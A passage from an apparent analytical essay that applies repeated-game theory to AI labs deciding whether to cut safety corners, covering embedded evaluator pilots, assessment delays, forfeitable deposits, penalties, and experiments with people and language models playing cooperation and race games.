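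OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

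Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

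Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Its staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on them but won't pass them to a rival.

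Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that these terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. An evaluator might learn from employees or internal messages about a skipped test that isn't recorded in the official documents. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

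### Whether the findings would come in time

In the release game, a rival needs to know only whether the lab was careful with each release. Redacted evidence is therefore less of an obstacle if the rival trusts the evaluator's verdict. But METR's published verdicts on Anthropic are about how large a risk is. A lab can skip safety work on a model that turns out to be low-risk, and a reciprocator would need to know that it had.

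The rival also has to learn the verdict before it commits to its next release. METR's 2026 assessments give some idea of the delay. They include the one in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

| What METR assessed | Date or period covered | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on automated research | February | 8 May |
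| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May |
| Anthropic's August report | Models as of 15 July | 5 November |
| Speed-up of AI research at Anthropic | October | 5 November |

With four joint releases a year, a finding has to come out within about three months to precede the next release. The third assessment took almost four months. A rival would most have wanted this assessment early, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The October assessment shows that METR can work much faster when it has extensive access. If joint releases were monthly, though, only the October assessment might have come out in time.

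A serious lapse at Anthropic could therefore become public before the next release, provided that METR's team was looking in the right place. The first OpenAI pilots are less likely to reveal a lapse that soon, because Apollo Research's four months will probably span at least one further release at a quarterly pace. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That may make the model safer, but the rival would learn of the problems later. A lab is deterred by the chance that others will notice its lapses, so the arrangements of autumn 2026 probably restrain Anthropic more than OpenAI. Nobody has measured that chance for either company, and it might be above or below the 38% in the earlier calculation.

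The later labs find out that a rival cut corners, the longer the final stretch of the game in which a lab can do so without punishment. If there are ten releases and each lab learns about a release only after the next one has gone out, retaliation for release 9 could come only at release 11, after the game has ended. An opportunist can therefore cut corners at both of the last two releases without risking retaliation.

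Even immediate and perfect monitoring can't deter an opportunist from skipping tests on the final release, because it has no later cooperation to lose. Discovering a skipped test before that release would matter only if someone outside the game, such as a regulator, could block it.

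## If nobody knows which release is the last

Backward induction starts from a known last release. No AI company announces in advance which release will be its last, and a race between two labs could end because one runs out of money, a government intervenes or a breakthrough makes further releases pointless. Whether this uncertainty sustains cooperation depends on what each lab knows about when the race will end and what it thinks its rival knows.

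### A constant chance of another release

Suppose that after every release there is the same probability *w* that another will follow. (In an earlier section, *w* was the chance of winning outright.) Both labs are known opportunists. They plan to be careful until somebody cuts corners, and to cut corners for good after that. The first release brings 1, the second brings 1 with probability *w*, the third with probability *w*², and so on, so steady care is worth

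1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 - *w*).

A lab that cuts corners gets *a* now and nothing from any later release. Care is at least as good if 1/(1 - *w*) is at least *a*, which means

*w* ≥ (*a* - 1)/*a*.

With *a* = 1.5 this threshold is one third, and neither lab has to be committed to safety. At the threshold, the game lasts only 1.5 releases on average. If *w* is 0.9, it lasts ten on average and each lab has an expected payoff of 10 from steady care, whereas two opportunists who know there will be exactly ten releases get 0.

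The threat to cut corners permanently is credible because neither lab can gain by being the only careful one. Tit-for-tat works less well between opportunists. When *w* is above one third, a lab whose rival has cut corners once does better to overlook it than to retaliate, because retaliating would lead the two to take turns cutting corners. The rival could therefore cut corners once and expect no retaliation.

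Constant corner-cutting is still an equilibrium, so an unknown end makes cooperation possible but not certain. A small chance that one lab is a reciprocator would rule out constant corner-cutting when *w* is above one third, for the same reason as in a game of known length.

The chance of another release may also change over time. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, give a general test for the same plan. At every release, the payoff from cutting corners must be no more than 1 plus the expected number of releases remaining. In the running example, a lab must expect an average of at least 0.5 more releases each time. The two labs may also disagree about *w*, and each lab's own estimate must pass the test. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, studies a similar problem where neither player knows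 how much the other values the future.

### RAND's race with a random end

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race with a random end between two countries, such as the United States and China. In each round, each country chooses baseline development or accelerated development, which puts less effort into limiting risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, has the same probability of arriving in every round, and its arrival ends the race. The chance that AGI does not arrive in a round is *p* in the report and *w* here.

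The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other *B*. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with a probability *x* below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by

*G* = (0.5 - *x*)(*A* - *B*).

If either country is accelerating when AGI arrives, both bear a cost *c*. In a single round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is greater than *c* and a stag hunt if *G* is less than *c*.

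In rounds without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. Each gets *C* if both keep to the baseline and *D* if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. Suppose both threaten to accelerate for the rest of the race after any breach. Baseline development then holds if

*c* + (*C* - *D*)*w*/(1 - *w*) > (1 - *w*)*G* + *w*(*F* - *D*).

The left side is what a country loses when restraint breaks down, and the right side is what it gains by being the first to break it.

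Abraham and colleagues put no numbers into this condition, but it can be illustrated with the release game's payoffs, *C* = 1, *D* = 0 and *F* = 1.5. If *G* and *c* are both zero, *w* must be above one third, as for the two labs. If *G* is 10 and *c* is 2, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round must be below about 31%, or below about 10% if *G* is 100. So restraint can last even when the prize is large, but only while the prize seems fairly distant.

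The report also considers countries that must choose one pace for the whole race. Restraint then requires (*G* - *c*)(1 - *w*)/*w* < *C* - *F*. With the same interim payoffs, the right side is -0.5, so restraint fails whenever *G* is above *c*, however long the race is likely to last. Cooperation in the first version therefore depends entirely on countries being able to retaliate.

Repeated play doesn't always help cooperation in such models. Root models the same rivalry and lists repeated play among the factors that make competition worse, along with pre-emptive strikes and destabilising "wonder weapons".

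### A latest date that everyone knows

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of reaching AGI may rise from round to round as knowledge accumulates. If labs can foresee this rise, they can stop cooperating long before it happens. In the release game, suppose both labs know that from release 8 on, the chance of another release will stay below some fixed number less than one third. Two opportunists will then cut corners from release 8 on and, by backward induction, on every earlier release too.

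A commonly known limit on the number of releases has the same effect as a known final release, even if the labs will probably never reach it. Suppose each release has a 90% chance of being followed by another, but both labs know that there can't be more than 100. The chance of getting to the hundredth is about 3 in 100,000. Backward induction from that release still implies that two opportunists will cut corners from the start. The argument is valid if the labs have common knowledge of the limit and of each other's opportunism, though managers seem unlikely to act on such a remote event.

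Uncertainty of this kind can even make a reputation less useful, because an uncertain last release has the same effect as one that matters less. In the ten-release game of Model 1, the rival was careful at release 9 in the hope of exploiting a reciprocator at release 10, and it needed to see at least a 33% chance that it faced one. That threshold rises to 37% if release 10 has a 90% chance of happening, and to 67% if it has a 50% chance.

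### When the length is not common knowledge

Two labs might both know how many releases remain without each being sure that the other knows. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that a very small gap of this kind is enough for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of finite length. The gap is small in three ways:

- The players always know the number of rounds, *T*, to within a fixed margin.
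- With probability 1 - ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to about ε*T* layers of "each knows that the other knows".
- The deviation of *T* from its expected value is exponentially small.

If ε is 1% and the game has about 1,000 rounds, the players are 99% likely to know the length exactly, with about ten layers of mutual knowledge. Backward induction to the first round would need nearly a thousand layers. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, needs a margin of only one round. However, its result is for Nash equilibrium, while the 1999 version uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats a player wouldn't carry out.

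*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* uses a simpler arrangement that makes it easier to see why this works. One player hears the true number of rounds and the other hears a number that is five too low, but neither knows which it has heard. Suppose there are 20 releases, and one lab hears 20 while its rival hears 15. The lab that hears 20 knows that the game will end at release 20 or 25. If it ends at 25, the rival must have heard 25 and would think that the end might be at 30, and so on. Each lab knows a latest possible final release, but no such limit is common knowledge, so the labs have no agreed last release from which to start backward induction.

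If the game continues past release 15, the rival knows that release 20 is the last. It stays careful through release 19 so that the lab will be careful at release 20, when the rival cuts corners. At release 20, the lab doesn't know whether that release is the last. Suppose it considers releases 20 and 25 equally likely to be the last. If the lab is careful and the game ends at release 20, it loses 0.5. If it is careful and the game continues, it gets 1 now, 4 from the next four releases and 1.5 from exploiting the rival at the end. Being careful therefore yields 3 on average, compared with 0.75 for cutting corners.

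Mutual care can therefore last until the next-to-last release, and in the experiment many players cooperated beyond the round they had been told was the last. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of this game. Neyman's result is limited in the same way, and more so, because it supports the same wide range of outcomes as the folk theorem.

### When one lab knows that it is about to stop

Suppose a lab learns that release 6 will be its last, and that the game will end when it leaves. If the rival doesn't know, the lab can cut corners at release 6 while the rival is careful. The lab then gets 1.5 and the rival gets -0.5. The lab would get 1 if it were careful too, and 0 if the rival also expected the end. Keeping the secret therefore gains the lab 1.5 at that release, compared with the rival knowing.

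A lab that learns its leaving date earlier doesn't cut corners earlier, because its care at release 5 keeps the rival careful at release 6. Until its last release, a lab that is about to leave acts exactly like one that is staying, so the rival can't use its safety record to predict its exit.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) analyses a game in which each player knows its own leaving date but not the other's. Its payoffs can be set to match those of the running example. If the dates are independent and the chance of both players staying for another round is at least one third, both can be careful until their own last round. The threshold is the same for two labs that know nothing about the end, so the only effect of private knowledge is that a lab is not careful in its own last release.

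The rival may see other signs, such as cancelled computing contracts or departing staff. Let *z* be the probability it assigns to the next release being the lab's last, and let *V* be what later cooperation is worth to it if the lab stays. The rival should remain careful if

*z* ≤ (1 + *V* - *a*)/(1 + *V* - *a* - *b*).

If the rival hopes for four more careful releases after the next one, it should stay careful as long as the probability that the lab is leaving is no more than 87.5%. If it hopes for only one, the limit is 50%. Suppose the rival starts with a probability of 10% and then learns of a cancelled contract, which is ten times as likely if the lab is leaving than if it is staying. The probability rises to 53%, so the rival should stop being careful if it hopes for only one more careful release after the next, but not if it hopes for four.

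A rival that secretly becomes certain of the date should cut corners one release before the lab does.

| Release | Lab that leaves after release 6 | Rival that hasn't heard | Rival that has heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 5 | Careful | Careful | Cuts corners |
| 6 | Cuts corners | Careful | Cuts corners |

The lab follows this plan as long as it thinks the chance that the rival has heard is at most two thirds. Above that, the lab would cut corners earlier, and simple plans like these fail. Salmi proves that cooperation can still last until the final few rounds for any probability below 1, if the game is likely to be long enough. In this equilibrium, a rival that has heard must choose at random whether to stay careful, and each time it stays careful, the lab becomes more confident that the rival hasn't heard.

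A government ban, for example, might also end the race for both labs at once. With the running payoffs, the simple plan of being careful until one's own last release fails if the labs' last releases are at least 50% likely to coincide. Salmi again finds a randomised plan that works for any probability below 1. The resulting advice for employers is to tell staff about coming changes privately instead of publicly. Similarly, announcing a final AI model would do more damage than a rumour that each lab thought the other might have missed.

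Players might also do better by refusing to learn when the game ends. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues found in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* that pairs who didn't know how long the game would last avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end. A company would find this hard to imitate when the end depends on its own plans.

### Deposits that a lab can forfeit

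If both labs do know which release is the last, they need something else to lose by defecting. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose letting each player pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after every round. The first player to defect or miss a payment forfeits its deposits, and everyone else gets theirs back at the end. Payment is voluntary, but in equilibrium each player prefers to pay.

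In the prisoner's dilemma, the stake must be at least what a player could gain by defecting in the last round. In the release game this is *a* - 1, or 0.5, half the value of one release with mutual care. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of releases. Each lab could pay in a stake of slightly more than 0.5 after release 9. Cutting corners at release 10 would then gain a lab 0.5 but lose it the stake, so it would be careful. If either lab had cut corners earlier, neither would pay in, and both would cut corners at release 10. A lab that cut corners at any earlier release would therefore lose the benefit of cooperation at release 10.

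The players must also be patient enough that cooperation could survive in an endless game. With the running payoffs, each must value the next release more than a third as much as the present one. Salizzoni and colleagues find that two or three rounds are then enough for most of the standard games they examine. An honest player loses only the use of its money for a while, so late deposits cost the least, but early ones are safer if players might withdraw from the agreement.

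The intermediary has to see what each player did, hold the money and apply a rule fixed in advance. In the paper's words, the mechanism "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". A bank could hold the deposits but couldn't tell whether a lab had skipped a test, so the real power would belong to whoever judged the releases, perhaps an outside evaluator. The paper allows forfeited money to go to the intermediary or the other players. That is harmless if violations are obvious, but it would give a judge with any discretion a reason to find violations.

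Salizzoni and colleagues leave imperfect monitoring to later work. If the judge noticed half of all lapses and wrongly accused a careful lab 5% of the time, the deposit would have to be at least 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1. Late findings would matter less for deposits than for retaliation, because the bank could hold the money for months after the final release.

Larger deposits might also remove the need to retaliate by rushing. The paper gives an example with more players in which deposits can support a milder response, where some players keep cooperating after a defection. Two labs could do something similar by each depositing slightly more than 5 before a ten-release game. If one lab cut corners throughout and its rival never retaliated, it would gain 5 but lose its deposit. The rival would stay careful to keep its own deposit. These deposits are about ten times the minimum, but one lab's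 lapse would no longer lead to a second rushed model.

### Penalties from an outside authority

A government with power over both labs could fine them, withdraw a licence or block a release. If a lab expects to pay more than 0.5 whenever it cuts corners, it is careful at every release, and the dilemma disappears. If the government detects only half of all lapses, the fine has to be above 1.

A fine that covered only the final release would work badly. Both labs would be careful at release 10 whatever had happened before, so neither could use that release to reward or punish the other, and two known opportunists would cut corners at releases 1 to 9. To avoid this, the fine would have to apply only to a lab that cut corners while its rival was careful. Release 10 would then be a stag hunt, and the labs could threaten each other with its worse equilibrium, in which both cut corners. A regulator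 would struggle to defend a rule that let both labs off in that case, so it is more sensible for the fine to cover every release.

The authority must also still be able to collect after the last release. It would have trouble collecting from a lab based abroad, or from one whose final model had given it a decisive advantage. A deposit is easier to collect because the lab has already handed over the money, but it too would have to be larger if rushing could win a decisive advantage.

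### Business that continues after the last release

The labs could instead share another business, such as a joint venture or a licence to use each other's patents, that continues after the releases stop. Suppose it brings each lab 0.1 per quarter and has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter. The future quarters are worth 0.9 in total, so a lab wouldn't risk them for the 0.5 it could gain at release 10.

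The labs can enforce this themselves by ending the business. Each must be free to leave, because the labs cannot threaten to end a contract that neither can cancel. Each must also be willing to leave and give up the profits. That is plausible if the business needs effort from both labs, because neither will keep contributing once it expects the other to stop. If the business also has a known end, the original problem may return. Joint ventures between competitors may also raise antitrust problems.

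Milchtaich and Weiss suggest a remedy that needs no enforcer. In their model, each round of cooperation makes the players care more about each other's payoffs. Suppose that after one careful release, a lab gives nine tenths of the weight to its own payoff and one tenth to the average of the two labs' payoffs, and that the weight on its own payoff shrinks by another tenth each time. From release 8 on, it would rather be careful if its rival is, even if there were only one release. Two such labs could be careful at all ten releases even if they knew the tenth was the last. This growing concern for the other player is easier to imagine in roommates, one of the paper's examples, than in companies that answer to shareholders.

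## What people and language models do in experiments

People often cooperate in games with a known last round, for several possible reasons. A selfish player may imitate a conditional cooperator, who never defects first, even in the last round, as in the 1982 theorem. A player may also be a genuine conditional cooperator, or may not have worked out backward induction yet. Experiments can partly separate these explanations, because imitators defect near the end, genuine conditional cooperators don't, and people who are learning backward induction defect a little earlier in each new game.

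### Changing the odds of facing a reciprocator

Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the theorem directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by varying the chance that a player's partner was a computer program playing tit-for-tat. Each player made 200 choices under one of four conditions. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes these conditions in a review of earlier experiments.

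| Condition | What people played | Chance that the partner was the program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer50 | 20 ten-round games | 50% |
| Partners | 20 ten-round games | None |
| Computer0 | 20 ten-round games | 0.1% |
| Strangers | 200 single-round games | None |

Players cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between and differed significantly from both extremes but not from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in all three ten-round conditions cooperated in round 1, and more than half still did so for at least six rounds. Fewer than 10% cooperated in round 10.

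Roughly as the theorem predicts, people cooperated more when a reciprocator was more likely, and stopped when a reputation no longer had any value. However, about half of the partners in Computer50 played tit-for-tat, so some of the extra cooperation may have come from meeting cooperative partners rather than from knowing the odds.

The one-in-a-thousand chance in Computer0 is too small to explain the cooperation there. In Model 1 with the running payoffs, a chance that small would not make the rival careful at any of ten releases, and the payoffs in this experiment were less favourable. If these players were building reputations, they must have believed that some humans were reciprocators too. Andreoni and Miller think such beliefs were justified and call the reputations "well-deserved", because some people in Strangers kept cooperating through 200 single rounds with no reputation to gain.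 By the last ten rounds, they did so less than 30% of the time. The experiment therefore supports both reputation-building and the existence of a real minority of cooperators. But we can't tell from single rounds whether those cooperators would have retaliated against a defector, as the theorem requires.

*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) summarises a 1988 experiment by Camerer and Weigelt with a repeated investment game. In each round, one player decided whether to trust a second player, who could then cooperate or defect. Camerer and Weigelt gave a few of the second players payoffs that made cooperating the better choice. The results fitted the reputation theory if the first players believed that another 17% of second players would cooperate against their own interest. Camerer and Weigelt then ran new sessions in which nobody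 had the special payoffs, and the theory with a prior of 17% predicted the results surprisingly well. This is some of the best evidence for reputation-building, because the 17% estimate came from earlier data. But when Neral and Ochs later changed the payoffs in a similar game, players reacted in the opposite way to what the theory predicted.

The theory predicts individual players' behavior less accurately. Cooper and colleagues compared 20 single-round games with two ten-round games. People cooperated more in the longer games, but their cooperation declined much more slowly than the theory predicts. In the second ten-round game, 67% cooperated in the first round and 27% in the last, when a selfish player would never cooperate. Cooper and colleagues estimated that only 12–13% of their players were altruists, and concluded that neither altruism nor reputation-building alone could explain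 the results. According to Cox and colleagues, only a quarter of the players behaved as reputation-builders should.

Reuben and Suetens (2012) separated the two motives by letting players who moved second choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Between one third and two thirds of those who cooperated did so only if more rounds were to come.

### Showing a partner's past play

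If cooperation depends on doubt about a partner's type, removing that doubt should end it. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 students at Ohio State University. In each round of a ten-round game, one player moved first and the other responded. Each student played five such games and then five more with new partners. The students did not learn until the second set began that their earlier choices would be visible to others.

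In both conditions, the second mover could see the first mover's record from the first five games. In one condition, the first mover could also see the second mover's. The table compares how often players cooperated. For second movers, this is how often they chose to cooperate if the first mover did.

| | Second mover's record hidden | Second mover's record shown |
|---|---|---|
| First movers, games 1 to 5 | 43.2% | 42.9% |
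| First movers, games 6 to 10 | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Second movers, games 1 to 5 | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Second movers, games 6 to 10 | 67.5% | 73.1% |

Many of the records showed that the second mover had betrayed a cooperative partner, which a reciprocator would never do. Step 1 of the 1982 proof implies that first movers who saw such a record should always have defected. But cooperation was slightly higher when first movers could see the records. The difference is too uncertain to establish that showing records increases cooperation (the two-sided p-values are 0.13 and 0.14), but it clearly didn't destroy cooperation.

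First movers who had rarely trusted anyone changed the most. When they could see records, 73% of them became trusting, compared with 32% when they couldn't. First movers who were already trusting cooperated for fewer rounds when they saw bad records.

Cox and colleagues suggest that people guess when their partner will defect and plan to defect just before that, without considering how the partner will reason about them. Such a player welcomes a partner who has usually cooperated until round 8, even though that partner clearly isn't a reciprocator. Cooperation can then last until the next-to-last round, even among players who think their partner is equally likely to start defecting in any round.

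The result counts strongly against Model 1, in which only one player's type is in doubt. It is less of a problem if the second movers also thought the first mover might be a reciprocator, because a second mover known to be selfish would then still have a reason to keep the first mover cooperating. Either way, people were more forgiving than the theorem implies, so a leaked memo revealing a lab's plan to cut corners might do less damage than Step 1 suggests.

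### How cooperation changes with experience

Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 ten-round games with changing partners. The round in which players intended to start defecting got earlier, from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, as if they were slowly learning backward induction. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the average first defection came later with experience, moving from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

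Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain the conflict after reanalysing five experiments with 340 players and running their own. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most of them adopt a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a planned round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for good. In Andreoni and Miller's data, 29% of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 79% in the last. As the erratic early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, even if players are planning to defect earlier.

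In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, varying the payoffs and the number of rounds. They also calculated how likely a player must think it is that the partner will cooperate until somebody defects, for doing the same to be as good as always defecting. In the notation of the release game, with *n* rounds, this is

-*b*/(*n* - *a* - *b*).

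| Payoffs | Rounds | Chance needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4, *b* = -2.8 | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| *a* = 4, *b* = -2.8 | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| *a* = 2, *b* = -1.4 | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| *a* = 2, *b* = -1.4 | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle games require the same chance, and players started them with similar levels of cooperation, although backward induction takes twice as many steps in one as in the other. So a longer game seems to help because cooperation is worth more in it, not because people find it harder to reason back from the end. The rival in the 1982 proof similarly risks one loss for a possible gain over many releases. For ten releases with the running payoffs, the chance needed is only 5.6%.

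Even in the game most favourable to cooperation, players still came to defect earlier with experience. Excluding round 1, the most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 games. In the favourable game, cooperation was still declining at the end of the simulation, but so slowly that first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a long time. In the other three games, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect. The evidence from this study therefore favours slow learning of backward induction as the main explanation, with committed cooperators playing at most a supporting role.

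*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment long enough to test whether cooperation keeps eroding. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people recruited online each played up to 400 ten-round games. For about a week they defected earlier and earlier in the games, but after that cooperation stopped eroding.

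It stopped because 36 of the players never took part in it. From day 7 on, each of these players played at least 80% of their games without planning to defect first. They earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. Most of the other 58 players moved to strategies in which they first defected between rounds 7 and 10. In an exit survey, 38 players said that they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did.

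This supports the view that conditional cooperators exist, and it supports the theorem's claim about how selfish players respond to them. The payoffs correspond to *a* = 2 and *b* = -1. With a 40% chance of a reciprocator, the method used earlier for Model 1 gives an end phase of four rounds, and the selfish players defected in those rounds. The match is only approximate because both players' types were uncertain in this experiment.

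However, 40% may be unusually high. More than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on the first day, compared with 40–60% in most earlier experiments. The payoffs favoured cooperation, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again, though they would not recognise them.

### People in an AI race

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to the AI setting but has no known end. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the higher the risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

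The 338 participants didn't behave as Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. They chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate test didn't predict their choices. The main finding, from a later exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80 to 90%.

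The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make another Unsafe choice more likely.

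Players who copied a rival's Unsafe choice may have been reciprocating to punish the rival, or they may have been trying to keep up, because an Unsafe choice also moved a player forward faster. The experiment doesn't test the 1982 theorem, because nobody knew which round was the last.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, again with a hidden end, and compared them with the human players. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and several were small, cheap versions. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 56% for humans and 73–83% for the three Gemini models.

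A model can come close to the human average and still behave differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano did so, but nothing in the state of the race predicted its choices well. The best predictor of human choices was what the rival had just done, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was who was ahead, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk in the instructions. Most models also repeated a few patterns of play, while the humans as a group used all eleven that Pham and colleagues identified.

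Some models may also understand the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Its choices could also depend on which letter stood for Safe. The larger models may follow the race better, but the detailed test didn't include them.

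Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five companies. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions gave the company's executive a high appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Adding companies didn't steadily raise or lower how often the models chose Unsafe.

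Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changes how many points each company gets when they all choose Safe. Each gets 1 point per round with two companies, 0 with four, and −0.2 with five.

### Language models with a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas in which the instructions gave the number of rounds, usually ten. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how three models behaved across the study's ten-round cooperation games.

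| Model | Early rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the reputation-builder in the 1982 theorem. In their reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation up to round 9, and about strategy and defection in round 10. But a model that followed the rule "cooperate, then defect in the last round" would make the same choices without any belief about its partner's type. It might write about reputation just because texts about the game do.

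Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a real reciprocator, cooperating 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. The strongest models in the study, including this one, played only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which always defected. Much of the fall in cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% may therefore be retaliation rather than a response to the end of the game. These models also played each program only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

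Cooperation also varied widely between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%, so we can't assume that later models will behave like these. A rival also can't predict how a company will act from how its model behaves, because managers decide when to release the model.

### From players to companies

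Most of the regular patterns above come from people who had played the same game many times. Two labs would go through their series of releases only once, so the closest comparison is with people's first games, which were much less orderly. In the seven treatments with eight or ten rounds that Embrey and colleagues collected from earlier studies, 36–61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and 14–37% in the last round. By the last game, 63–93% cooperated in the first round and 0–27% in the last. Labs without practice might cut corners earlier than the theorem predicts, but they might also be careful at the final release, when the theorem predicts that an opportunist would cut corners. Lab managers do have experience of other kinds of competition, which the students in these experiments mostly lacked.

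A company's staff also changes during the series. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, one night away undid some of what players had learned. Cooperation in the first game of a day was higher than in the last game of the day before, by about 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10. New managers who hadn't yet learned to expect a betrayal near the end could prolong cooperation in the same way. But they might also be unwilling to retaliate as their predecessors would have, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to be careful.

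Companies usually make important decisions in groups. Kagel and McGee (2016) compared individuals with teams of two who could discuss each choice privately. Teams were less cooperative at first, but cooperation didn't disappear. In their discussions, teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round earlier. Cox and colleagues report that Kagel and McGee found no sign of teams trying to pass for a cooperative type, which the 1982 theorem assumes an opportunist does. A lab's managers would have far more time and advice than two students, so they might reason further ahead.

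Companies releasing models also face far higher stakes than players in even the highest-stakes experiments, and the experiments give little guidance on what difference that makes. When Clark and Sefton (2001) raised the stakes in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the second player reciprocated slightly more often in the United Kingdom but less often in the United States. The committed players in the study by Mao and colleagues gave up part of their earnings, which averaged about $107 for a month of play, and could stay in the game however much they lost to the others. A company that kept losing revenue to its rival might run out of money or face investors who wanted new managers.

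## Whether today's labs resemble the committed type

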